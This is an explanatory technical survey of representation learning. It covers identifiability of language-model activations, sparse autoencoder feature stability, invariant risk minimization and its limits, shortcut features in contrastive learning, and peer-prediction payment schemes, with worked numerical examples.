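A language model's activations may contain many concepts, such as tense, sentiment and topic, and researchers would like to know whether the data determine them. In a standard language model, the probability that word y follows text x is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the list of last-layer activations and g(y) is a list of numbers for each word. Multiplying every f(x) by an invertible matrix and adjusting g(y) to compensate leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) reviews a theorem that, if the texts and words are varied enough, two such models with identical next-word probabilities have the same last-layer activations up to an invertible linear map.

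A linear probe that works on one of these models has an equivalent on the other. But the matrix relating their activations can be a rotation, so the theorem doesn't show which directions correspond to which concepts. The theorem also requires the models' probabilities to be identical, and the same paper shows that two models with nearly the same probabilities can have very different activations.

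*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) argues that activations are approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of concepts, such as how likely it is, given the text so far, that a sentence is in the past tense. If so, recovering concepts is more like separating the voices in the microphone example than recovering factors from pictures. But Comon's theorem also requires independent sources, and concepts in text are often correlated.

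Some evidence suggests that methods with identifiability guarantees can find known concepts. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) adapts the time-based approach to language model activations. Its experiment used pairs of words that differ in gender, number, comparison, tense or negation. Within each category, the differences the method found between paired words had an average correlation above 0.86. But people chose the categories and pairs in advance, so this doesn't show that the method could find concepts nobody had thought of.

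*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) found that the part of the activations that represents a concept, such as gender or profession, may not be uniquely determined in BERT, an older language model.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

Sparse autoencoders are the most common tool for finding concepts without labels. They rewrite a model's activations as a sum of features from a large dictionary, and training encourages them to use only a few features for each input. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) note in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that learning such a dictionary is very similar to ICA, but with noise and more sources than recordings. Comon's theorem doesn't cover that case. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, found the exact condition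 under which the weights are still recoverable. Even with the weights known, recovering three voices from two microphones takes a further assumption, such as that few people speak at once, because there are only two equations for three unknowns.

A simple test is to train the same autoencoder twice with different random seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. With a dictionary of about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. Features varied with the seed across three language models and several types of autoencoder. Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each input (TopK) depended more on the seed than an older type that penalizes the total strength of the features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide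 up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more encouraging account of the mismatch. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next word. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns. In artificial data where the true features were known, separate runs found the same low-dimensional space but divided it into different features. This resembles the Gaussian rotation, in which the data determine the plane but not the axes.

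*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) cites a proof by Joshi and colleagues that autoencoders trained on the differences between paired texts can identify concepts if few concepts change within each pair. Typical sparse autoencoders don't have this guarantee.

### Choosing among the factors

Even a method that recovered every factor perfectly would not show which one the user wants. If it returned two numbers for each of the politicians' statements, one for truth and one for party, the user couldn't tell from the data which number was truth or which end of its scale meant "true".

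A few hundred labels would be enough to choose among the features. A dictionary of 131,000 features gives 262,000 candidate rules, because each feature could mean either "true" or "false". If one of these rules is always right, the formula for a finite set of rules shows that labels for about 310 randomly chosen examples are enough to find a rule that is at least 95% accurate, with 95% confidence. Without labels or some other outside knowledge about truth, all 262,000 candidates remain.

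## Does stability across environments rule out misleading features?

One way to find the right feature among many that go along with a label is to compare data collected under different circumstances. A cause usually keeps its relation to the label when circumstances change, while a coincidence usually doesn't. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of telling cows from camels in photographs. Cows may stand on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. That difference is a clue that the green background is a spurious feature, one that goes along with the label in the available data but not in general. A classifier that relies on it will fail on a cow at the beach.

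Methods that look for features that are stable across environments also use labels, so their results show how much a consistency requirement can achieve with more information than label-free methods have.

### Environments

An environment is a group of examples collected under the same circumstances, such as in one hospital, country or year, and the learner is given the environment of each example. Engineers often discard this information by shuffling their data. For example, in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the writers were mixed so that the training and test images would be alike.

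Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate what shuffling hides with a chain in which x₁ causes y and y causes x₂:

- y = x₁ + noise
- x₂ = y + other noise

Suppose x₁ causes y and y causes x₂, with y = x₁ + noise and x₂ = y + noise. Both x₁ and the noise in y have variance v, which changes between environments, while the noise in x₂ always has variance 1. The best prediction of y from x₁ is x₁ itself, whatever v is. The best prediction from x₂ is v/(v + ½) times x₂, which is 0.5x₂ if v = 0.5, 0.95x₂ if v = 10 and 0.98x₂ if v = 20. Only the cause, x₁, predicts y with the same coefficient in every environment. But a learner that sees both variables when v = 10 will give x₂ a weight of 0.91 and x₁ only 0.09, because x₂ predicts y more accurately in that environment.

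### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a representation g, which turns each input x into features, and a classifier w, which turns those features into a prediction. Let Rₑ be the average loss in environment e. IRM solves a problem with two levels:

- choose g and w to minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘g),
- subject to w being the best possible classifier on top of g in every environment separately.

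The background fails this constraint. The chance that a green picture shows a cow differs between the two countries, so if g measures only how green a picture is, no single w is best in both.

The constraint is hard to enforce, because checking it means solving another optimization problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. They let g produce the prediction directly, multiply it by a number w fixed at 1, and measure how much the loss in each environment would change if w moved slightly:

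Σₑ [Rₑ(g) + λ·(dRₑ(w·g)/dw at w = 1)²]

If w = 1 is the best multiplier in every environment, all the derivatives are zero, so the penalty is zero too. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. Most experiments use this version, called IRMv1.

### Colored digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested it on MNIST digits colored red or green. The label marks whether a digit is in the range 0–4 or 5–9, but they flipped 25% of the labels at random, so even a classifier that recognizes every digit is right only 75% of the time. They then chose colors that mismatched the label in 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

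In the training data, predicting from the color is correct 85% of the time on average, and predicting from the digit is correct 75% of the time. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the pooled data, so it learns to rely on the color. In the test environment, predicting from the color is correct only 10% of the time.

The penalty reverses this preference. Write the label, the digit's range and the color each as +1 or −1, and let the loss be half the squared difference between prediction and label. If a rule predicts c times the color, the derivative in each environment is c² − cm, where m is the average of color times label. Since m is 0.6 in one training environment and 0.8 in the other, no nonzero c makes both derivatives zero. With the compromise c = 0.7, the derivatives are 0.07 and −0.07, and their squares add up to 0.0098. For a rule that predicts c times the digit's range,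 m is 0.5 in both environments, so c = 0.5 makes the penalty zero. The digit rule's total loss is 0.75, compared with 0.51 for the color rule, but its loss plus penalty is lower once λ is above about 25.

| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

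IRMv1 came close to the accuracy of the network that couldn't see color. But Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen IRMv1's settings partly by its accuracy in the test environment, and a real user wouldn't have data from that environment.

The penalty also has a degenerate solution. A rule that always predicts 0 has zero penalty, because multiplying 0 by any number changes nothing. An independent reproduction, *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, roughly matched the published accuracies but found training unstable. When the penalty was weighted too heavily, the network gave every image the same output and accuracy stuck at 50%. In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), one way of training IRMv1 ended with a loss of 0.69 on all three classification tasks, the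 loss from always answering "50%". The paper's own variant came within 0.06 of an ideal reference classifier.

### What invariance cannot exclude

Suppose the average label given a feature s is the same function k(s) in every environment the learner has seen.

1. In each of these environments, k is the best classifier on top of s, so the rule k(s) satisfies IRM's constraint.
2. The constraint therefore can't exclude s, and if k(s) has a lower loss than every other rule that satisfies the constraint, IRM must choose it.

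Stability does not rule out a misleading feature that has the same relation to truth in every training environment. If the environments are different years of political statements, and party matches truth 60% of the time in every year, then party is an invariant feature. That relation might break down in some other environment, but the training data would be the same whether or not it did. Errors in the labels cause the same problem. If the people who label statements hold the same false beliefs in every environment, then what they believe predicts the labels better than truth does, and just as consistently.

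### How many environments are enough?

A learner can also build a stable feature out of unstable ones. Suppose each photograph has one score for how green the ground is and another for how cloudy the sky is, and each score varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1. The averages for cows are as follows, and the averages for camels are their negatives.

| | Green | Cloudy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
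| Country A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Country B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Test country | −2 | −1 | −3 |

Neither score has a stable relation to the label across countries A and B, but their sum does, so IRM does not rule it out. Judging by the sum correctly identifies 98% of the animals in those countries but gets 98% wrong in the test country. With a third training country where both averages were 2, neither the sum nor any other weighting of the two scores would be stable across all three.

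*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) assumes that each class has normally distributed features and that the observed data are a linear mixture of them. It proves that, except in special cases, invariant risk minimization then finds the right rule if there are more environments than unstable features. Otherwise, its best solution uses unstable features. With too few environments, a rule that uses only unstable features can even make fewer training errors than the best stable rule.

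If the mixture is nonlinear, even that many environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a rule that ignores the unstable features near the training environments and uses them everywhere else. With 1,000 unstable features, such a rule can differ from the right one on fewer than one training example in ten trillion, so its penalty is almost zero. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like a rule learned by ordinary training, and if the unstable relations are reversed there, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time. The theorem shows that the objective barely distinguishes this rule from the right one, but not that training a network would produce it.

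### When the penalty misses the stable rule

Kamath and colleagues found a different problem that persists even with unlimited data and any number of environments. They reduced the colored digits to two inputs, the digit's range and the color. The digit's range disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment, while the color disagrees with it 20% and 25% of the time in the training environments and 90% of the time in testing. The table shows the average loss of three rules.

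| Rule | Training, 20% mismatch | Training, 25% mismatch | Test, 90% mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Digit only (exact IRM) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Penalty with very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Training with the penalty produces a rule that depends on color even more than the rule from ordinary training does. When the digit and the color both point to a positive label, this rule predicts 0.96. When only the digit does, it predicts 0.29. In the first training environment, the correct averages are 0.95 and 0.38, so one prediction is slightly too high and the other too low. The penalty only measures whether multiplying all the predictions by the same number would help, and here it wouldn't, because the two errors cancel. The rule violates the full constraint, which requires the prediction for each feature value to be correct.

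The errors also cancel in the other training environment and in any further environment of this kind. Each environment gives one equation, which changes linearly with the color's mismatch rate, so any two equations imply the rest. With more environments, training with the penalty would produce the digit rule only if the average mismatch rate were between about 29% and 71%.

All three rules make the same yes-or-no predictions in this example and differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a version with real digits, IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ordinary training, although the theory predicted a higher one. On the original colored digits, IRMv1 did much better than ordinary training.

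### Comparisons with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ordinary training with 13 methods for coping with new environments. They used seven collections of images, including colored digits, photographs and drawings of the same objects, and pictures from wildlife cameras. For each collection, they held out one environment at a time, trained on the others and tested on the one held out. They tried 20 random settings for each method and repeated the study three times, training 58,000 models in total.

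The table includes V-REx and CORAL. V-REx, from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, penalizes differences in loss between environments. CORAL matches the averages and correlations of the features across environments.

| Method | Average accuracy, seven collections | Colored digits | Colored digits, settings chosen on the hidden environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.6% | 51.5% | 57.8% |
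| IRM | 65.4% | 52.0% | 67.7% |
| V-REx | 65.6% | 51.8% | 67.0% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 51.5% | 58.6% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beat ordinary training by more than one point. That holds for the results in the table, but when they chose settings by leaving out one training environment at a time, CORAL averaged 65.0%, against 63.2% for ordinary training. They found no statistically significant improvement.

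On colored digits, IRM's 10-point advantage appears only when its settings are chosen using labels from the held-out environment. Settings chosen on the training environments lead to a model that relies on color, because color predicts the labels there.

The other collections may have left little room for improvement. In an earlier version of the study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) noted that, outside colored digits, the environment changes which images occur but probably not how they relate to labels. Arjovsky and colleagues had expected ordinary training to do well in such cases, since people usually label pictures by looking at them, in much the same way everywhere.

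Recent work hasn't overturned these results. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) also attributes many earlier gains to inconsistent testing, and reports that accuracy still drops sharply under natural changes of environment, even for methods that do well on artificial ones. Cheng et al. (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, describe V-REx as more stable in practice than IRM, but note that researchers designed these methods mainly for classifying images or tables, not for generating text.

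The problem also occurs outside artificial data. In *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025), a stronger link between color and vehicle type in the training pictures raised a detector's scores on test pictures with the same bias, but lowered its score for trucks on unbiased pictures by 21%.

### Which environments make the method work

IRM is most likely to work when the misleading relation varies a lot between environments and the wanted one stays the same. Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, extended the colored-digits experiment and found that IRMv1 worked better when the color's relation to the label varied more in training. The earlier calculation shows why. The best compromise between the two environments would have about three times the penalty if the color mismatched the label in 30%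 and 10% of images instead of 20% and 10%. However, Guo, Zhang and colleagues, in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, found that IRM can become much worse when the spurious feature is very strongly tied to the label.

A few environments are sometimes enough. Arjovsky and colleagues simulated predicting a quantity from its ten causes and ten effects. With three environments that differed in their noise, IRM recovered the causes more accurately than ordinary training, usually by a factor of ten or more. For the two-input version of colored digits, Kamath and colleagues prove that any two different environments are enough for exact IRM, though not for the penalty. This fits Rosenfeld and colleagues' count, because color is the only unstable feature.

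Kamath and colleagues also prove a more general result for data with finitely many possible inputs and labels. If the probabilities are an analytic function of the environment (a sufficiently regular kind of function), then almost any two environments are enough for exact IRM to identify the relations that hold in every environment. If the probabilities only change continuously, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough, since a relation can stay constant throughout the range seen in training and change just outside it. The learner can't tell from the training data which case applies.

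The choice of environments also matters. Two random halves of one collection have the same relations, so comparing them can't show which relations are stable. Splitting the data by an arbitrary property can create differences, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that it can also introduce spurious relations and destroy the stable one.

Even natural environments can make a useful feature look unstable. The paper on risk extrapolation points out that when the label causes the features, as an illness causes symptoms, environments may differ only in how common each label is. Suppose 80% of influenza patients and 20% of patients with colds have a fever. At a hospital where half the patients have influenza and half have colds, 80% of those with a fever have influenza. At one where a fifth have influenza and the rest have colds, 50% do. Each illness causes fever equally often at both hospitals, but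 exact IRM would reject a rule based on fever.

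## Which shared features does contrastive learning keep?

Contrastive learning finds features without the labels that invariant risk minimization uses. It trains a network to match two altered copies of the same input, such as two crops of one photograph, among copies of other inputs. The engineer still influences which features the network keeps by choosing the alterations, since a feature that the alterations destroy can't help to match the copies. But two copies usually share many features, such as color, shape and background, and the network may need only some of them to make the match.

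A well-known version for images is SimCLR, from Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of photographs and make two altered copies of each by cropping it at random, changing its colors and blurring it.
2. Run each copy through a network called the encoder, which produces a list of numbers, the copy's representation. A small extra network turns this into a shorter list, the embedding.
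3. Compare each copy's embedding with that of its partner and those of all the other copies in the batch.
4. Adjust both networks so that partners become more similar to each other than to the other copies.

Engineers then discard the extra network and keep the encoder. To see what information a representation holds, researchers usually freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on its output, using labels. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, this classifier was right 76.5% of the time, matching a standard network trained with labels from the start.

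### The InfoNCE loss

Let s⁺ be the similarity between a copy and its partner, and s₁, s₂ and so on its similarities to the comparison copies. SimCLR measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which runs from −1 to 1. The loss, usually called InfoNCE, is

L = −ln [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sᵢ/τ)) ]

The fraction is the probability the network gives to the right partner. A lower temperature τ gives more weight to the most similar comparisons.

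Suppose a batch contains two copies each of a cat photograph and a car photograph. The first copy of the cat has a similarity of 0.9 to the second and similarities of 0.1 and 0.3 to the copies of the car. With τ = 0.5, the three exponentials are 6.05, 1.22 and 1.82. The fraction is 6.05/9.09 = 0.67, and the loss is 0.41. An encoder that gave every photograph the same embedding would assign each of the three candidates a probability of 1/3, for a loss of ln 3 = 1.10. The comparison copies therefore rule out this constant solution, which would be optimal if training only rewarded similarity between partners.

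### Several representations with the same loss

Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares, and the alterations change neither color nor shape. The embedding is a single number, either 1 or −1, and each copy has one comparison picture. With τ = 0.5, the loss is 0.02 if the comparison picture has the opposite number and 0.69 if it has the same one.

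An encoder that gives 1 to red pictures and −1 to blue ones has an average loss of 0.36, because half of the comparison pictures share the copy's color. An encoder that separates circles from squares has the same loss, and so does one that groups red circles with blue squares, which few people would want. No encoder that outputs only 1 or −1 can get a lower loss, because any two-way split puts at least half of random pairs on the same side. The loss therefore doesn't determine whether the encoder keeps color or shape, even with unlimited pictures.

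If we enlarge the embedding to two numbers, the encoder can place the four kinds of picture at the corners of a square. The loss then falls to 0.24, so training favors storing both features.

Real photographs offer shortcuts of this kind. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues found that different crops of one photograph usually have similar color histograms, which count how many pixels have each intensity. The histograms alone can distinguish photographs, so an encoder could match crops without recognizing any objects. They suspected this was why cropping alone produced poor representations. When they made random color changes eight times as strong, accuracy rose from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change lowered the accuracy of a network trained on labels from 77.0% to 75.7%.

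### Easy features crowd out harder ones

An encoder suppresses a feature if its output doesn't depend on that feature, even though both copies share it. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) built images in which they could control how strongly two features competed. In one experiment, they placed two handwritten digits on a canvas 112 pixels wide. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80. After training the encoder, they tested how well a linear classifier could recognize digits of each size, shown one at a time.

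| Width of the other digit | 20 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit, trained on labels | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Small digit, SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | 98.7% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 20.3% |
| Small digit, SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | 97.8% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 39.9% |
| Small digit, untrained network | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.5% |
| Other digit, SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% | 99.4% |

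SimCLR learned a small digit almost perfectly when the other digit in the image was the same size, but almost nothing about it when the other digit was much larger. The small digit was just as visible in both cases, and a network trained on labels still recognized it. A lower temperature delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

They also printed digits over ImageNet photographs. The more distinct digits they used, the better the representation worked for recognizing digits and the worse it worked for recognizing the objects in the photographs. When they trained with object labels instead, the digits made little difference.

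The most extreme test gave each image a random number, stored in extra channels next to its red, green and blue ones. The alterations didn't touch these channels, so both copies of an image had the same number. With fewer than 15 bits of random number, encoders trained on small photographs ignored the pictures completely. This happened partly because a short number nearly identifies an image within a batch. A ten-bit number has 1,024 possible values, so in a batch of 1,024 images, only about one other image has the same number as a given image. Once the encoder reads the number, it has few candidates left for the matching copy, and learning about the picture lowers the loss only a little more. Larger batches don't solve the problem, because each added bit doubles the batch needed, and 30 bits would take a batch of more than a billion images.

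A variational autoencoder, which has to reconstruct its input, was much less affected by the random numbers. Matching copies of an image requires only enough information to distinguish it from other images, whereas reconstruction requires information about the whole picture. Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that these images are artificial, but the color histograms suggest that ordinary photographs contain easy features too.

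### Harder comparisons exchange one feature for another

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that suppression can occur even when the loss is fully minimized. They assume that independent features generate each input, and that each feature alone is rich enough to spread the embeddings evenly over the available space. An encoder that outputs only the color then gives both copies the same embedding and spreads different inputs as widely as possible, so with unlimited comparisons, no encoder has a lower loss. An encoder that outputs only the shape does equally well. For any feature, then, some of the best encoders keep it and others discard it.

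A lower loss can come with a worse representation. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders with different settings on pictures that varied in color, shape and texture, with ten values of each. Encoders with a lower loss tended to represent color better but shape and texture worse, so choosing the encoder with the lowest loss would probably favor color over shape and texture.

They then made the matching task harder by lowering the temperature or by choosing comparison pictures that looked more like the original. Encoders became better at shape and texture but worse at color. In the example of circles and squares, color stops helping with the match if every comparison picture has the same color as the original. An encoder that reads only color then has a loss of 0.69, no better than a constant one, while an encoder that reads only shape still has a loss of 0.36. Robinson and colleagues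 prove that if all the compared pictures share a feature, every encoder with the lowest possible loss suppresses it. Harder comparisons therefore let an engineer push training away from a known shortcut, but they may also suppress a useful feature.

### When the encoder keeps everything the copies share

Contrastive learning can also provably keep all the shared information. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, divide the hidden factors behind an input into content c, which the alterations never change, and style s, which they may change. Their theorem concerns an encoder g that minimizes

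E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

Here x̃ is an altered copy of x. The first term penalizes differences between the two outputs, and the entropy H rewards spreading the outputs evenly over the available range. InfoNCE approaches an objective of this kind as the number of comparisons grows. The theorem concludes that g(x) = h(c), where h is an invertible function. The representation then holds all the content and depends on nothing else. It assumes that:

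- the process that turns factors into inputs is smooth and invertible, so two different combinations of factors never produce the same input;
- the factors are continuous, and all combinations of their values can occur;
- the alterations leave the content exactly as it was, and every style factor has some chance of changing to any value near its current one;
- the encoder has as many outputs as there are content factors;
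- training finds the lowest possible loss, with unlimited data.

Unlike independent component analysis, the theorem doesn't require the factors to be independent. Its proof starts from the fact that the best encoder gives both copies the same output. If that output depended on style anywhere, a small change of style there would make the copies' outputs differ, so the output can depend only on content. Spreading the outputs evenly prevents the encoder from giving different contents the same output.

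This is consistent with the result of Robinson and colleagues. In their proof, one feature is enough to fill the embedding. Here, the embedding has exactly enough dimensions to hold all the content, and the encoder must use all the content to spread its outputs evenly. When von Kügelgen and colleagues gave the encoder too few output dimensions in simulations, it learned a mixture of part of the content. With too many, it also stored some style.

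The theorem guarantees that the encoder recovers the content as a block, but not that it separates the individual features, because h can be any invertible function. Suppose the alterations move a circle around the picture but leave its size and brightness unchanged. For a circle with size 0.9 and brightness 0.5, the encoder might return those two numbers, the rotated pair 0.82 and 0.18 from the earlier example, or a more complicated invertible function of them. Nothing in the data favors one of these over another, and a linear classifier may be unable to read size from the encoder's output.

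For the politicians' statements, a useful alteration would be to rewrite each statement in the other party's vocabulary. Party would then be style, and the encoder would drop it. But the block would still mix truth with the topic and everything else that the rewriting preserves. (Truth is also a yes-or-no property, while the theorem assumes continuous factors.)

A representation that discards style can still help to predict it when content influences style. In simulations with five content and five style factors, the representation explained 98% to 100% of the variation in content. It also explained 80% of the variation in style when content influenced style, compared with 7% when the two were unrelated. Similarly, if true statements came mostly from one party, a representation that kept truth and discarded party would still help to predict party.

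The assumption about alterations is hard to meet in practice. von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered pictures of seven kinds of object, such as teapots and cows, and tested how well the representation predicted each hidden factor, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With large random crops alone, the representation scored 1.00 on background color and 0.28 on the kind of object. With color changes alone, it scored 0.42 on the kind of object, and with both, 0.97. When the researchers rendered each object again with different positions or colors, instead of altering the finished picture, the score was always 1.00. Neither crops nor color changes altered the kind of object, but with only one of them, the encoder could still use another feature that was easier to pick up.

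### The network and the optimizer

Many encoders can share the lowest loss, so something else must determine which one training finds. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with inputs that are strings of 1s and −1s. The first few positions determine the label, and the alterations shrink the values at all the other positions by a random factor. This seems like a good alteration because it changes only information irrelevant to the label.

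| Representation | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect, constructed by hand | 4.939 | 100% |
| Spurious, constructed by hand | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Linear network | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear network had a higher loss than the two-layer one but was far more accurate. Shrinking a number doesn't change its sign, so a flexible network can always identify which string a copy came from and give all copies of that string the same arbitrary embedding. Randomly exchanging the embeddings of whole strings turns a good representation into a bad one. Partners still match and other strings are still as far apart overall, so the loss stays the same, but the embeddings are no longer related to the label. A linear network can't perform this exchange.

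Earlier theory avoided the problem by assuming that altered copies of different inputs from the same class often coincide, much like the links between neighbors in self-training. Saunshi and colleagues tested this by training a classifier to identify which of 5,000 small photographs from one class an altered copy came from. The classifier was right more than 99.5% of the time, so overlap between copies can't fully explain contrastive learning's success.

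They then added a few pseudorandom pixels to each photograph, so that its copies were always identifiable. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer reached a very low loss but scored close to chance when tested on the labels. A ResNet, which processes images through small local filters, ignored the added pixels and did well despite a much higher loss.

Text gave similar results. Saunshi and colleagues trained three models to match news articles after deleting 30% of the words, then tested whether the representations revealed each article's topic. The simplest model, which averages a list of numbers for each word and ignores word order, was right about 90% of the time. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, reached a very low loss on the matching task but did badly on topics. Limited flexibility is often a disadvantage, but here it kept the simplest model from learning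 the unwanted solutions. *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) shows that a model of limited capacity recovers the groupings in the data that suit its architecture and ignores many others.

In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) attribute suppression to simplicity bias, the tendency of common training methods to find simple solutions. They study a linear model and define the simplest solution as the one with the smallest weights. Some solutions with the lowest loss respond to the feature that separates the classes. But if the embedding is too small for all the features, the simplest solution keeps only those that vary most.

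Suppose pictures of cats and dogs have a variance of 0.8 in fluffiness, 0.7 and 0.6 in two background features, and 0.5 in the feature that separates cats from dogs. If the embedding has three numbers, the solution with the smallest weights uses one for a constant and the other two for fluffiness and the first background feature, so it doesn't encode the difference between cats and dogs. An embedding of five numbers would have room for the constant and all four features. The theorem doesn't prove that ordinary training finds the solution with the smallest weights. Training did find it in the simulations, but the general question remains open. Label-free probes of language models have a similar tendency to favor prominent features.

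*The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that when the training pairs don't meet a diversity condition, minimizing the contrastive loss doesn't recover the arrangement of the hidden factors, no matter how much data there is. The network's architecture then has to supply the missing constraint.

### Ways to keep more features

The most direct remedy is to alter the easy feature, as SimCLR does with color. This requires knowing which feature is the shortcut and being able to change it without damaging the rest. It is harder for models that learn by matching photographs with captions, because the caption replaces the second copy of the photograph. Such a model probably learns little about details that captions seldom mention, and changing that would require different captions.

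A larger embedding can also help. Xue and colleagues added one random bit to photographs from 20 broad classes. Accuracy rose from 23.5% to 57.4% as they widened the network and its embedding, though a wider network might have done better even without the bit. When handwritten digits carried 15 random bits, a larger embedding no longer helped. Their theory predicts this when there are very many possible irrelevant features and the alterations disturb them less than they disturb the class feature.

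Robinson and colleagues suggest a method that doesn't require knowing the shortcut. It lowers the similarity between partners by a small amount ε, raises the similarity to every comparison by the same amount, and trains on both the original loss and this harder one. In the cat and car example, ε = 0.1 raises the loss from 0.41 to 0.56. The change weakens whichever features currently separate the copies, so learning other features lowers the loss more. At all three temperatures they tried, the method improved how well the encoder represented color, shape and texture, all at once. Gains on real data were smaller. Accuracy on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs rose from 80.4% to at most 81.1%. On medical images, the representation explained 62% of the variation in a measure of lung function, up from 57%.

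Training can also use labels. Xue and colleagues combined the ordinary loss with one that treats all examples of a class as partners. On handwritten digits with random bits, this raised accuracy from 61% to 79%. With the label-based loss alone, however, the encoder tends to lose distinctions within each class. In one experiment with 20 broad classes of photographs, the encoder learned to distinguish the 100 narrower classes within them during the first 200 passes through the data, then gradually lost that ability as training continued.

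## Can truthful answers be rewarded when nobody can check them?

The methods for combining votes take the votes as given, but people can choose what to report and how much effort to put in. Students who grade each other's essays, for example, may give everyone full marks without reading the essays. A teacher who knew the right grades could reward accuracy. Peer prediction is a family of payment schemes for cases where the payer never learns the right answers and can only compare people's reports with each other.

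In the theory, each rater privately observes a signal, such as liking or disliking a product, and then reports a signal, truthfully or not. Two raters' signals are related because both depend on the quality of the same product. The payer tries to create a truthful equilibrium, in which everyone reports honestly and nobody can expect a higher payment by changing only their own reports. The main weakness of these schemes is that other equilibria may also exist.

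### Paying for prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) shows that rewarding people when their reports match can encourage lying. Suppose half of all products are good, and a rater likes a good product with probability 0.85 and a bad one with probability 0.45. Someone who dislikes a product should still expect the next rater to like it, with probability 0.54. If the reward depends only on matching, this person does better by claiming to like the product.

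Miller and colleagues reward prediction instead. The payer picks another rater as a reference, uses the first rater's report to calculate the probability of each report the reference rater could make, and pays

ln P(reference rater's report | first rater's report)

| First rater's report | Probability that the reference rater likes the product | Payment if the reference rater reports "like" | Payment if the reference rater reports "dislike" |
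|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.71 | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| Dislike | 0.54 | −0.62 | −0.77 |

If the reference rater is honest, someone who disliked the product expects 0.54 × (−0.62) + 0.46 × (−0.77) = −0.69 from saying so, and 0.54 × (−0.34) + 0.46 × (−1.24) = −0.75 from lying. This works because the logarithm is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected payment is highest when the probabilities being scored match what the person believes. The payer can add a constant to make every payment positive, and scale the payments up to make the effort worthwhile.

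The payer has to know the probabilities, and the raters have to agree with them. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating them from past ratings.

The scheme also has an equilibrium that gives raters a higher payment than honesty does. If everyone always reports "like", each rater gets −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 for honest raters. Nobody gains by switching alone, since a report of "dislike" would get −0.62. Jurca and Faltings proved in 2005 that, with one task, two raters and two possible signals, any scheme that asks only for signals and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium with a higher payment (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, 2016).

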